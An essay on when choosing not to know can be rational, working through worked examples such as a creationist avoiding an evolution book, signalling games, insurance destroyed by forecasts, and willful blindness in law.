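Oster and colleagues conclude that people who avoid the test aren't necessarily making a mistake. That is right if we judge them only by how well they satisfy their own preferences over the whole period. But these people believe things their evidence doesn't support, and they keep those beliefs by refusing the test. The woman who suffers 10 units of dread at even odds is a better example of ignorance that benefits someone, since she needs no false belief.

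### Confidence as a means

People's beliefs about their chances of success can affect those chances, as well as how they feel. Golman and colleagues suggest that a weak teacher might teach better, at least for a while, if he never looks at his ratings, and that an anxious student might do worse in an exam after a poor score in a practice test.

*Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, describes a less direct way confidence can help. It relies on the common weakness of giving extra weight to immediate burdens. Suppose a student values passing an exam at 100 units. Studying will take 40 units of effort next week, and she can't pass without it. Today she thinks studying is worthwhile if it gives her more than a 40% chance of passing. But next week the effort will be immediate and the exam still some way off, so she will value passing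 at only 80 units and will study only if she thinks her chance is above 50%.

If her real chance is 45%, an accurate belief will lead her to give up on something she now thinks worth doing. If she wrongly believed her chance was 55%, she would study, and by her current standards she would gain 45 − 40 = 5 units on average.

The same weakness can make it sensible for her to avoid the truth even if she believes nothing false. Suppose her credence is 55% and her evidence supports it. She will study, which is worth 15 on average. A free practice test would move her credence to either 65% or 45%, with equal probability. At 65% she would study, for an expected gain of 25, but at 45% she would give up and get nothing. Taking the test is therefore worth 12.5 on average, 2.5 less than skipping it.

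Too much confidence does harm even in this example. If her real chance were 30%, believing it was 55% would lead her to study at an expected loss of 10. Bénabou and Tirole also considered tasks in which ability makes up for a lack of effort. In such a task, a student who is sure she will pass may not study, and she would do better if she were less confident. It is also hard to become overconfident on purpose, because someone who knows she tends to forget her failures has reason to doubt that she has had as few as she remembers.

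The mechanism is plausible, but the theory that inflated beliefs help people is much better developed than the evidence for it. The examples of the teacher and the student in Golman and colleagues' review only suggest what might happen, and other work in the review shows how such beliefs can do harm. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock and others had pairs of people negotiate the settlement of a lawsuit. Those who learned which side they were on before reading the case materials made more biased predictions of the judge's ruling, although they were paid for accuracy. They also failed to settle more often, which cost them money. Bargaining depends on the other person too, so this doesn't refute Bénabou and Tirole, whose student is struggling only with herself. The Huntington's study is closer to her situation, and the optimists in it seem to have gained some peace of mind but planned for the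 wrong future.

### Was the information ever free?

Defenders of Good's theorem have a standard reply to the crime novel. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, consider a friend who offers to tell you how your novel ends, or to give you the details of your own surprise party. Like Ahmed and Salow, they don't count such learning as free, because the knowledge directly changes how good the outcomes are. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes this as the received wisdom: supposed exceptions involve a hidden cost, and once it is out in the open the agent can weigh it against the benefit of a better choice. (Wheeler himself thinks there are exceptions of other kinds.)

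The reply works well for the woman at risk of Huntington's. The test was worth 15 to her for planning, but the extra dread reduced its value by 20. The theorem covers only the planning value, which it guarantees can't be negative. The test would therefore have harmed her through dread, without making her plan any worse.

Treating the spoiler as a fee works less well for the novel. A fee is the same whatever one does next, but the reader loses 7 units from the spoiler if she goes on to read the novel and nothing if she reads the biography. So she can't work out the summary's value and then subtract a fixed amount. A commenter on the blog post suggests treating reading the novel in suspense and reading it with the ending known as two different acts. Looking at the summary then removes the first act from her menu, and the theorem applies only when the menu stays the same.

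On either description the theorem remains true, but it is less useful as a guide than it seemed. If "free" excludes everything an agent might mind about knowing, she can't tell from its price whether information is free. She first has to work out what it would be like to know, which is the question she wanted help with. Anyone who gives this reply therefore concedes that a person can have a good, foreseeable reason to turn down a relevant truth that would take no money, time or effort to obtain. Kornhauser takes much the same view in *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*. He considers choosing ignorance neutral with respect to instrumental rationality, since whether it helps depends on the person's ends and on the advantages and drawbacks of knowing.

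The student and her practice test are a harder case for the reply. A low score needn't upset her, and it doesn't change what passing is worth to her today or how likely she is to pass if she studies. She is worse off because she will react to the score by making a choice she now thinks is wrong. This harm comes through her decision, and the theorem was supposed to rule out harm of that kind. The proof does so only by assuming that, whatever she learns, she will do what is best by her current standards.

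## The creationist who gains by not learning evolution

The student with the practice test would have lost out through her own bad choice, but people can also lose because of how others react to their beliefs. Suppose a woman belongs to a creationist community, whose members hold that God made each species separately, and values her standing in it at 100 units. A free book on evolution would bring her a practical gain of 5 units by helping her breed livestock and understand why antibiotics stop working. But the book has a 0.3 chance of convincing her. If it did, there is a 0.5 chance that her neighbours would notice, and she would then lose her standing.

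Her expected loss from reading is 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15. Reading has a net value of 5 − 15 = −10, so she does better not to read the book. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because knowing would change the payoffs, as it did for the reader of the crime novel.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. Here are three variations, each of which changes one of them:

| | Practical gain | Chance the book convinces her | Chance the neighbours notice | Expected loss of standing | Value of reading |
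|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | −10 |
| She can hide her belief | 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 2 |
| She is a biologist | 30 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | 15 |
| She is hard to convince | 5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If only one number changes, she breaks even when the neighbours would notice one time in six, when the book has a 10% chance of convincing her, when the practical gain is 15, or when her standing is worth about 33.

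### How likely the book is to convince her

Suppose the creationist counts as convinced once her credence in evolution reaches 0.9. If she trusts herself to learn properly, the credences she might end up with must average out to her present one. Her 0.3 chance of reaching 0.9 then requires a present credence of at least 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so she already has serious doubts about creationism.

A firm creationist whose credence in evolution is only 0.05 can't think the book has more than about a 6% chance of convincing her. She expects to lose at most 2.8 units of standing, so by her own estimate she should read it and collect the 5. Oddly, the doubter has the better reason to avoid the book. The exception is a firm creationist who fears that clever arguments would talk her into a mistake. She doesn't trust her own learning, so the averaging rule doesn't apply to her.

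Evidence from American schools suggests that a firm creationist who studies evolution might unexpectedly come to accept it. Arold (2022), in *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom*, compared neighbouring year groups in states that had expanded or cut the coverage of evolution in their science standards. Pupils didn't choose the standards, so the differences between year groups are a fair guide to the effect of the teaching. According to Arold, comprehensive coverage rather than none raised approval of evolution in adulthood by 33 percentage points. That is close to the 0.3 in the example, but it describes everyone who went to school in a state, and members of a close creationist community are probably harder to persuade. The same change raised the share of people who worked in life sciences by 23%, but this is only 0.04 percentage points because few pupils will ever be in the biologist's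 position.

### Knowing a theory without believing it

The woman's neighbours object to her believing evolution, not to her knowing what the theory says. If she could learn it without coming to believe it, she would gain the 5 and risk nothing.

Many people do seem to know what the theory of evolution says without believing it. In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, Dan Kahan analysed the results of an 18-question science comprehension test taken by about 2,000 Americans. One question asked whether humans developed from earlier species of animals. Among people with an average score on the whole test, someone relatively unreligious had about an 80% chance of answering yes, and someone relatively religious about 30%. Greater scientific ability didn't close the gap, and even religious people who scored in the top 1% had only about a 23% chance of answering yes. But when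 the question began with the words "according to the theory of evolution", religious and unreligious people of similar ability gave very similar answers. Kahan concludes that the original question measures people's identity rather than what they know.

Everhart and Hameed (2013), in *Muslims and evolution*, interviewed 23 physicians of Pakistani origin at a convention in the United States. Fourteen accepted evolution, three rejected it and six gave other answers. Twenty of the 23 considered it relevant to medicine, including two of the three who rejected it. One who rejected it thought humans share genes with apes and bacteria, but said his religious beliefs prevented him from accepting that humans evolved from earlier species. Three people are too few to show how often doctors who reject evolution still consider it relevant, and the interviews didn't test how well anyone understood the theory.

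*The making of a Pakistani Veterinarian in Kentucky*, from Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, describes one of the doctors in Everhart and Hameed's research as disbelieving evolution "at home" and believing it "at work". On this account, a belief exists only as part of a bundle of mental states that lets a person do something, such as practise medicine or belong to a congregation. The doctor's two beliefs would therefore conflict only if the things they let him do interfered with each other.

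This is hard to reconcile with credences, since nobody can have both a high and a low credence in the same proposition. The two activities also may not stay separate, since the doctor's daughter may ask him over dinner where people came from. He could be described more simply as using the theory without believing it, much as a surveyor measures a garden as if the earth were flat. On either description, he gets the practical gain and keeps his standing.

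It is less clear how many people can count on doing the same. Kahan cites classroom research in which students who rejected evolution learned the theory but were no more likely to believe it afterwards. PsyPost reports a survey of 724 religious people by Jensen and colleagues, which found no relationship between scientific reasoning ability and acceptance of evolution. By contrast, *No Missing Link* (2018), a representative survey of 1,100 Americans, found that people who knew more about evolution were more likely to accept it. These results are compatible, because being good at reasoning is different from knowing a particular theory. The last survey doesn't show whether knowledge led to acceptance or the reverse, but Arold's comparison of school years suggests that teaching led to at least some of the acceptance. The classroom lessons were brief, whereas Arold measured approval years later,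 so a creationist who still rejects evolution after finishing the book may come to accept it later.

### When avoiding the subject is rational

The creationist's choice passes Williams's test only if it responds to her evidence about the effects of knowing about evolution, but she needn't get everything right or calculate anything. Most choices come from habit and feeling, and calculating before every one would waste too much time.

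To test whether the creationist's refusal to read the book depends on what she stands to lose, suppose she moved to a city where nobody cared what she thought about fossils. If she then became willing to read it, her earlier refusal probably did depend on what she stood to lose. If she still refused, she may simply be squeamish, and her earlier refusal served her interests only by luck.

Often the person doesn't realise that she is avoiding anything. Williams considers this the hardest kind of case, because hiding a danger from yourself knowingly is different from doing it without noticing. He still thinks such ignorance can be rational, since unconscious processes can be very sensitive to a person's interests. But he accepts that a person who deliberates can take more into account. An alcoholic in denial, for example, protects herself from a painful thought, but the denial does her terrible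 harm.

The creationist could also misjudge what is at stake. She may overestimate how harshly her neighbours would treat her, or forget that people who leave one community often find another. Her estimate of the practical gain from learning evolution is even less reliable, since it is hard to judge how useful a subject is without studying it, and people who think a theory is false tend to think it useless. A girl who refuses to take biology at fifteen may put the gain at 5 when she is giving up a career worth 30. If her evidence supported the lower figure, she made a reasonable bet that turned out badly. If she never considered the career because the thought was unwelcome, she fails Williams's test.

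A reviewer of Williams's paper objected that false beliefs can help people only in the short term. Williams replies that motivated ignorance is often short-sighted but sometimes serves people in the long term too. His main example is a voter whose political group rejects the scientific consensus on climate change. Her vote will matter as little in thirty years as it does now, but if she disagrees with her friends, they could shun her for as long as she knows them. Kahan makes the same argument about ordinary citizens.

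Williams distinguishes voters who want to show off their loyalty from those who only want to avoid condemnation. Both kinds typically think they are just following the evidence. He also describes people who dislike government regulation and therefore deny a problem that regulation would be needed to solve. To support his view, he cites research in which partisans gave up money to avoid hearing the other side.

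He says that the voter gains almost nothing from the truth even if she is altruistic, which seems hasty. Suppose an informed vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better result is worth 1 unit to each of 100 million people. To someone who cares about them all equally, the vote is worth 10 units. That could outweigh a modest loss of standing, though not the creationist's loss of 15 units.

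A rival explanation of the voter's ignorance is that her trusted sources are wrong. People learn most of what they know about science from others and tend to trust members of their own group, so she may be misinformed without wishing to avoid the truth. Williams accepts that his account needs to address this possibility more fully. If somebody she trusted offered her an unwelcome fact, she would listen if she had merely been misinformed, but she would have a reason to change the subject if she were protecting her standing.

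A choice that benefits each person can still harm the group. Suppose the creationist's village has 1,000 people in her position, and each one who reads the book makes every other villager 0.02 units better off, for instance by using antibiotics more carefully. Each reader would lose 10 units on average but bring the others about 20 in total. If everyone read it, each would be about 10 units better off than if nobody did, but each would do better still by leaving the reading to the others. Kahan calls this kind of reasoning "collectively disastrous" when citizens apply it to shared dangers.

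This objection doesn't show that the creationist has chosen badly for herself. If she cared about her neighbours' good as much as her own, reading would be worth about −10 + 20 = 10, and she should read. If she doesn't care about them that much, her ignorance may be selfish, but it still serves her aims.

The penalty for believing in evolution also depends on how many of her neighbours reject it. If most of the village changed their minds at once, hardly anyone would be left to punish her. More information therefore won't help much as long as the first people to accept it are punished. Williams recommends reducing the penalty instead, for example by encouraging respected members of a group to disagree in public. Teaching a whole school year together might work partly because no pupil would have to change her mind alone.

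### Ignorance or pretence

If the book convinced her, the woman could keep going to church and say nothing, but hiding her change of mind would take effort. She would have to watch what she said to her husband, teach her children things she thought false and sit through sermons in silence. The table above leaves out this effort when it suggests that she should read the book if there is only a 10% chance that her neighbours would notice the change.

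Suppose this strain would be worth −10 units to her over the years. She has a 0.3 chance of having to bear it, so it reduces the value of reading by 3, from 2 to −1. She is then better off staying ignorant, even though she is good at hiding what she thinks. Any strain above about 7 units would have the same result.

Discovery might also be worse for a hypocrite than for an honest doubter, because her neighbours might forgive a change of mind but not years of lying about it. If being caught lowered her payoff by 200 units instead of 100, reading would be worth 5 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 200 = −1, even without any strain. If she has never read the book, she is telling the truth when she says that she believes in creation, so questioning her won't expose a lie.

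Her ignorance still leaves her with a smaller secret if she knows that she avoids the book because it might convince her. A shrewd neighbour could draw it out by asking why she never opened the book. Williams suggests that people may benefit from not knowing their own motives, because they can then sincerely deny avoiding anything. In a creationist village, though, hardly anybody is likely to ask why she hasn't read about evolution.

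She also has to choose between ignorance and pretence before she reads the book, because she can't go back to ignorance afterwards. This gives her another reason to wait, since she can still read it next year, when the village may have grown more tolerant or she may have found work elsewhere.

The biologist does better by pretending. Knowing the theory is worth 30 to her. If she could keep her neighbours' chance of noticing down to 10%, with the same strain of 10, reading would be worth 30 − 3 − 3 = 24, compared with 15 if she read and made less effort to hide what she thinks.

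### A creationist who would change his aim

A preacher wants to convert as many people as possible to creationism. If he doesn't read the book, he expects to make 100 converts. Reading it would help him answer objections and raise the number to 105. But there is again a 0.3 chance that it would convince him of evolution, and then he would give up preaching before converting anyone. Reading therefore gives him an average of 0.7 × 105 + 0.3 × 0 = 73.5 converts, 26.5 fewer than not reading, so not reading better serves his present aim.

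The preacher's loss from reading does not depend on neighbours, since he would lose just as much if he lived alone and posted his pamphlets to strangers. But if the woman's neighbours stopped caring about evolution, reading would become worth the full 5 to her. Being good at pretence helps her but not him, because although he could go on preaching what he no longer believed after reading the book, he would no longer want to.

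They would also feel differently afterwards. If the woman lost her standing, she would still want it and would probably wish she had never opened the book. The preacher would no longer want converts, so he would have no such regret and might even be glad to have read it. The change is a loss only by his current goals, but those are the goals he has to decide by. The imaginary paperclip-making machine in Häggström's (2021) *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* likewise judges any proposed new goal by how many paperclips would result.

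A real preacher may not want converts for their own sake. Most people who spread creationism do so because they think it is true. They want others to know the truth, and making converts is a means to that. Suppose that a convert is worth 1 unit to such a preacher if creationism is true and −1 if it is false, that his credence in evolution is 0.3, and that the book would settle which is true. If he doesn't read it, he can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 units. If he does, he can expect 73.5 as before, because he will preach only if creationism is true. Reading the book is now worth 33.5 units to him.

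*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that people often give up their childhood goals as they learn more, because a better understanding of the world can show that a goal was misguided or even meaningless. Protecting a belief doesn't serve a goal that depends on it in this way.

How much the woman values her standing could also depend on what she believes. She might value it at 100 because she thinks her community is right about God and the world, but at only 30 if it were wrong about where species came from. Her expected loss from reading would then be 0.3 × 0.5 × 30 = 4.5, just under the 5 she would gain. Many religious people, though, have less at stake in the question than she does in this example. Arold found that expanded teaching of evolution did not make people less religious, and ten of the 23 doctors in Everhart and Hameed's study chose the most popular view, that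 all species evolved under Allah's guidance.

The preacher gains from ignorance, then, only if he wants converts whether or not creationism is true. But if what he wants doesn't depend on its truth, it is puzzling that learning it is false would make him stop seeking them. The most likely explanation is that the belief sustains his motive without being his reason for it. He may love the cause as other people love a football club, for the company and the struggle, and find that he can no longer care about it once he thinks it is false. Such a man has a reason to leave the book unread, but he would need to know himself unusually well to be sure that this describes him.

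## When others react to what one knows

The creationist's neighbours minded what she believed, but people can also react to someone's knowledge just because it changes what is best for them to do. Suppose the merchant who sells saffron bulbs hears that the farmer has had her field surveyed. If she then asks him for bulbs, he can tell that saffron will bring her 60 more than barley would, so he can raise his price by almost 60. That reduces the survey's value to her from 18 to almost nothing, though she doesn't lose by it, because she can still plant barley. In other cases, reactions like the merchant's leave a person worse off than if she had learned nothing.

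### A card game

Anna and Ben are guessing the colour of a card, which is equally likely to be red or black. Anna guesses aloud, and then Ben does. If they name the same colour, each gets $2, whether or not they are right. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

If neither has seen the card, Ben should name the colour that Anna didn't. That gives him an even chance of $6, or $3 on average, whereas copying her would bring him only $2. Anna also gets $3 on average.

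Now suppose Anna looks at the card first and Ben sees her do it. He can infer the colour from her guess, so he copies it and each gets $2. Her look was free and perfectly accurate, yet it lowered her expected winnings by a dollar. Lying doesn't help her, because as long as Ben copies her she gets $2 whatever she says. He would stop copying only if he thought she lied more than a third of the time, and in that case she would do better to tell the truth. Anna should therefore refuse to look, and make sure that Ben sees her refuse.

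*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) describes a version in which both players see the card, with the same result, and credits it to Bruno Bassan and others. The idea is older. *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) cites a 1990 paper by Morton Kamien, Yair Tauman and Shmuel Zamir for an example of a player who does worse by being better informed. Zamir was also one of Bassan's co-authors, so the game may well have come from the earlier group. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, by Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, studies how far an outsider can steer a game just by choosing what to tell the players. In the card game, an outsider could harm Anna by showing her the card while Ben watches.

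### Knowing and seeming to know

Anna's average winnings depend on whether she has looked and on whether Ben thinks she has:

| | Ben thinks she hasn't looked | Ben thinks she has looked |
|---|---|---|
| Anna hasn't looked | $3 | $2 |
| Anna has looked | $6 | $2 |

If Anna looks in secret, she names the right colour, Ben names the other one, and she wins $6. Whatever Ben thinks, looking itself never lowers her winnings. They fall when Ben believes she has looked, even if he is wrong. If he is sure she has looked when she hasn't, he copies her blind guess and she gets $2.

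A slight suspicion that she looked does not change Ben's choice. If he thinks there is a one in five chance that she looked, he should think her guess has a 60% chance of being right. Naming the other colour is then worth 0.4 × 6 = $2.40 to him, which is still more than copying her is worth. He switches to copying once he thinks the chance that she looked is above one in three.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected that such stories usually compare two different games. When Anna openly looks, Ben's information changes as well as hers. Neyman instead put both possibilities into one larger game and let only one player's information improve. He proved that this player can't be worse off in equilibrium, where nobody could gain by changing only their own strategy. In the card game, this amounts to holding fixed the probability Ben assigns to Anna having looked. If it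 is one in five, she wins $6 if she has looked and $3 on average if she hasn't. If it is one in two, she gets $2 either way. Seeman (2013), in *I'd Rather Stay Stupid*, says more simply that new information can't reduce a player's payoff if the other players don't know about it.

Neyman's result is close to Good's theorem. If Ben's behaviour doesn't depend on whether Anna looks, she can treat him as part of the world, like the soil in the farmer's field. A defender of the theorem could fairly say that looking harmed Anna only because Ben saw her do it. But it is often hard to look without being seen. An oil company, for example, can't drill a test well without its rivals noticing the rig.

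Whether Anna should look openly also depends on what Ben knows. Suppose he has already seen the card. If Anna guesses blindly, she gets $2 when she is right and nothing when she is wrong, or $1 on average. If she looks too, they both name the right colour and she gets $2. She therefore gains $1 on average by looking openly, whereas she lost $1 by doing so when Ben had not seen the card.

### Pure conflict and pure cooperation

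In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player can safely learn more even if her opponent sees her do it. She has a strategy that guarantees her a certain average payoff whatever her opponent does, and against a good opponent she can't expect more than that. She can still use that strategy after learning something, so the average she can guarantee doesn't fall.

The card game is different because Anna could guarantee herself only $2. She expected $3 because it suited Ben to disagree with her. She lost the extra dollar, and Ben lost a dollar too.

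Even in a zero-sum game, an announcement that both players hear can harm one of them. The following example is from Lehrer and Rosenberg, with a story added. Anna and Ben each choose left or right without seeing the other's choice, and a coin lies covered on the table. If both choose left, Ben pays Anna $1. If both choose right, he pays her $1 only if the coin shows heads. Otherwise nobody pays.

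| Who sees the coin before choosing | What Anna wins on average |
|---|---|
| Neither | About 33 cents |
| Only Anna | 50 cents |
| Both | 25 cents |

If only Anna sees the coin, she can choose right on heads and left on tails, which wins her $1 half the time whatever Ben does. But if Ben sees it too, he chooses right whenever it shows tails and pays nothing. Anna loses more from Ben seeing the coin than she gains from seeing it herself.

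Teams, whose members all want exactly the same thing, are at the other extreme. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel contrast them with games in general, where extra information can hurt some or even all of the players. It can't hurt a team, because the team can always keep to the plan it would have followed without the information. Openly learning more is therefore dangerous mainly where people's interests partly conflict and partly agree, which covers most of ordinary life. In *Positive value of information in games*, Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues looked for conditions under which more information still helps every player.

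### Watching a rival

The information in these games can also be about what the other player is doing, not just about a card or a coin. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives the example of two competing producers, one of whom can see how much the other has made before deciding on her own output.

Suppose two salt makers supply the same town. The price of a sack is 12 minus the total number of sacks they bring to market, and salt costs nothing to make. If neither can see what the other is doing, each brings 4 sacks. The price is then 4, and each earns 16.

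Now suppose that one of them can see her rival's cart before she loads her own, and he knows it. He brings 6 sacks. Her best response is to bring 3, which lowers the price to 3. She earns 9 and he earns 18, so being able to see his cart has lowered her earnings by 7. She would like to warn him that she will bring 4 sacks whatever he does. But once his 6 sacks are on the road, carrying out the warning would reduce her earnings from 9 to 8, so he has no reason to believe her. If he knew she couldn't see his cart, she wouldn't need to warn him.

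Spying on him secretly would do her no harm. He would bring 4 sacks as before, and she would bring 4 too after seeing them.

Partial information can be better than full information or none. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) considers a player who can pay for a chance of seeing her rival's move. In one of its games, lowering the price helps her at first. But if the price falls too far, her rival switches to a safe move that she can't exploit, and she ends up worse off than if she couldn't buy the information at all. If she always sees his move, he always plays safe and both get nothing.

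Awaya and Krishna (2020) describe a different disadvantage in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*. They study games in which each player is unsure about both the state of the economy and what the other will do. The player who knows more about the economy may earn less than her rival, because she can be less certain of his behaviour than he is of hers. This result compares the two players with each other, so it doesn't show that the better-informed player would gain by knowing less.

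### News that ruins insurance

Two farmers have fields on opposite banks of a river. This year the river will flood one bank or the other, with equal probability, so one farmer will end up with 100 and the other with 0. Each farmer's utility is the square root of her wealth. This makes them averse to risk, because the first 50 adds about 7.07 to a farmer's utility and the next 50 adds only about 2.93.

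1. If they do nothing, each has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, which averages 5.
2. If they agree that the lucky one will pay the other 50, each is certain to have 50, with a utility of about 7.07.
3. If someone announces which bank will flood before they have made the agreement, the lucky farmer won't sign it. One gets 10 and the other 0, so beforehand each can expect only 5.

The announcement therefore lowers each farmer's expected utility by 2.07. She would get a utility of 5 from having 25 for certain, so hearing the forecast is as bad for her as losing half of a certain 50. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect after Jack Hirshleifer, whom Lehrer and Rosenberg credit with observing in 1971 that extra information need not make people better off. Rasmusen (2009), in lecture slides on game theory, gives the same kind of example with two workers, one of whom will be promoted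 and the other fired. He advises that they "should cover their ears and refuse to listen" if a helpful outsider offers to tell them which.

The forecast harms the farmers because they could share the risk only while both of them faced it. If they hear it after signing, it does no harm. Neither farmer reasons badly or is upset by the bad news itself.

The forecast might also be useful, for example by giving the unlucky farmer time to rescue part of her crop. If she could save more than about 17, both farmers would be better off hearing the forecast, even if they hadn't insured each other. They would do better still if they agreed to share whatever they end up with before hearing the forecast. If the unlucky farmer saved 30, each would then have 65, with a utility of about 8.06.

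Either farmer might be tempted to find out privately. If one did so without her neighbour suspecting, she would sign only if her own bank was going to flood. On average this would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7.07, or about 8.5, to her. Her neighbour would average only about 3.5, because she would receive nothing when her own bank flooded but would still have to pay out when it didn't. A neighbour who suspected this would refuse any agreement the first farmer was willing to sign, and both would be back at 5, so both do better if neither can find out.

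People who take genetic tests face a similar problem. If a woman learns that she will develop Huntington's disease, insurers may all refuse to sell her life insurance once they know the result. She therefore has a reason to buy insurance before she takes the test, and insurers have a reason to worry about customers who have secretly taken it.

### The seller who hasn't asked

Another advantage of poor information, which Rasmusen mentions, is that people are more willing to trade with someone if they don't fear she knows more than they do. Suppose a woman inherits a painting that is equally likely to be an original or a copy. A collector would value an original at 5,000 and a copy at 1,000, while she would value them at 4,000 and 800.

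If the collector is sure that she has never had the painting appraised, they can trade based on its average value to each of them. That value is 3,000 for him and 2,400 for her, so they might settle on 2,700.

If he knows she has had it appraised but she can't prove the result, he should wonder why she is willing to sell. At 2,700 she would keep an original and sell only a copy. He therefore won't pay more than 1,000, and they might agree on 900 if it is a copy. She will either keep an original worth 4,000 to her or sell a copy for 900, which averages 2,450. So the appraisal leaves her 250 worse off, even if it was free.

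A certificate he trusted would solve the problem. She could then sell an original for, say, 4,500 and a copy for 900, which again averages 2,700. But a trustworthy forecast destroys the farmers' bargain.

A secret appraisal would be the most profitable for her. She would keep an original and sell a copy for 2,700, for an average of 3,350. As in the card game, she benefits from knowing but is worse off if others think she knows.

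### Out of reach of threats

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being out of reach of messages can be an advantage, because a threat can't influence someone who never receives it. Suppose a blackmailer has a woman's private letters and can arrange for a newspaper to get them on Friday unless she pays him 10. Publication would harm her by 50 and him by 5. If his demand reaches her, she will pay. But if he knows that she is at sea and can't be reached until Saturday, the arrangement can only harm him, so he won't make it and she keeps her 10.

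Her ignorance saves her only if he knows about it. If he wrongly believes that she is at home, he will make the arrangement, his demand will lie unopened on her doormat, and she will lose 50, which is worse for her than receiving the threat.

In one of Schelling's examples, two parachutists have landed some way apart and need to meet. Each would rather the other did the walking. If one announces by radio that he is staying where he is and that his receiver is broken, the other can't argue with him and has to go to him.

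Lacking a skill can have the same effect as lacking a receiver. Seeman imagines two students with a joint assignment of ten questions, each building on the one before. They can't exchange work, and both get a point for every question that either of them solves. Each question takes 0.1 points' worth of effort, except that the last three would take the weaker student 1.1 each. She would never do those three, so the stronger student does all ten and is left with 9 points, while she does nothing and gets 10. If she became equally good, they might settle on her doing all the work, which would leave her with 9. Improving might not hurt her, since the stronger student might still do everything, but she can't gain from it.

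Ignorance of a secret can protect people in a similar way. A shop assistant who doesn't know the combination of the safe can't reveal it, and a sign on the door saying this may keep robbers away. But if a robber comes in and doesn't believe the sign, the assistant is in more danger than if she knew the combination. *Epistemic and Instrumental Tradeoffs* cites another example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under Stalin, it was extremely dangerous to know that his wife hadn't died of appendicitis if the secret police visited.

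Rasmusen adds that someone who is usually in a strong position may do better not to know when that position is weak. A union negotiator who doesn't know that the strike fund has run low will hold out as firmly as ever, and an employer who knows that the negotiator never looks at the accounts can't infer anything about the fund from her confidence.

Messages can also harm a listener without containing any threat. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) gives an example in which a cautious player goes left or right, and her opponent then picks one of two outcomes. On the left she could get 0 or 2, and on the right 1 or 3. She doesn't know how he will choose, so she judges each direction by its worst outcome and goes right. He then picks the outcome that is better for him, which gives her 3 and him 2. But suppose he first commits, truthfully,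 to giving her 2 if she goes left. Left now guarantees her more than right does, so she goes left, which gives her 2 and him 3.

She would have done better not to listen, but she could not have known this in advance. By her own cautious standard, his promise raised what she could count on from 1 to 2. Her loss is more like Harry's bad luck with his flight than like Anna's loss in the card game, which Anna could foresee. She would also have avoided the loss if she had known more, because she would have ignored his promise had she known that he would give her 3 on the right. Artemov and Prud'homme prove that a manipulator needs few such disclosures even in longer games. If each player makes ten two-way choices, the game can end in more than a million ways, but ten true statements are enough to bring about any ending that this method can produce.

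### Ignorance as an excuse

Sometimes people trust a decision more because the person who made it lacked certain information. Orchestras hold auditions behind a screen, and in double-blind drug trials neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the drug. Kornhauser points out that trials use blinding partly because people who try to ignore what they know don't fully succeed. He also mentions jurors, whom judges often tell to disregard testimony they have already heard. Unlike Savage's shopper, who was free to ignore how the grapes tasted, a juror may not be able to ignore a confession.

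Ignorance can also protect people from blame, because we usually blame people less for harm they didn't know they were causing. That gives them a reason not to find out. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). In the open version of their experiment, people chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. Of the 19 people, 14 chose the even split.

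In another version, participants still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but they didn't know which option was better for the stranger. The stranger was equally likely to get $1 with the $6 option and $5 with the other, as before, or the reverse. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button. Only 18 of 32 clicked. Among the 16 people for whom the stranger's payments were the same as in the open version, only 6 chose the $5 option.

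A steady concern for the stranger can't explain this. Suppose a woman values each dollar the stranger gets at 50 cents of her own. In the open version, the even split is worth 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 to her and the selfish option 6 + 0.5 = 6.5, so she shares. In the other version, if she doesn't click, she should take the $6, which is worth 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 on average. If she clicks, half the time she will find a conflict and choose the even split, worth 7.5. The other half, she can take $6 while the stranger gets $5, which is worth 8.5. Clicking is worth 8 on average, so she should click. Anyone who values the stranger's dollar at more than 25 cents should share in the open version and click in the other one. Anyone who values it at less should not share, and would click only out of curiosity.

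Some people evidently shared because they didn't want to be or feel knowingly selfish. For them, clicking changes the payoffs, as reading the summary did for the reader of the crime novel, because taking the $6 feels worse once they know it leaves the stranger with $1.

The original experiment was small, but later ones have supported its finding. Linh Vu and colleagues pooled experiments with more than 6,500 participants in *Ignorance by Choice* (2023). When people could easily learn how their choice would affect somebody else, 40% chose not to. People were 15.6 percentage points less likely to act generously when they could stay ignorant than when the experimenters told them the consequences.

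Wanting an excuse probably explains only part of this. Some participants may have been inattentive or unwilling to make a small effort. Others may have planned to take the larger sum anyway and so had no use for the information. The people who chose to find out were more generous than those who were told without asking, which suggests that the less generous tended not to ask.

### How the law answers

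Many crimes require knowledge, so someone who drives a borrowed car across a border with no idea that it contains drugs usually commits no crime. If the law had no further rule, couriers would benefit from not checking what they carry.

Suppose a stranger offers a woman a fee worth 5 units to drive his car across a border. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the car contains drugs. If it does, there is a 20% chance that the police will find them, and a conviction would be worth −100 to her.

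| | Ignorance is a complete defence | Choosing not to look is no defence |
|---|---|---|
| She drives without looking | 5 | 5 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = −11 |
| She refuses the job | 0 | 0 |
| She looks, and drives only if the car is clean | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |

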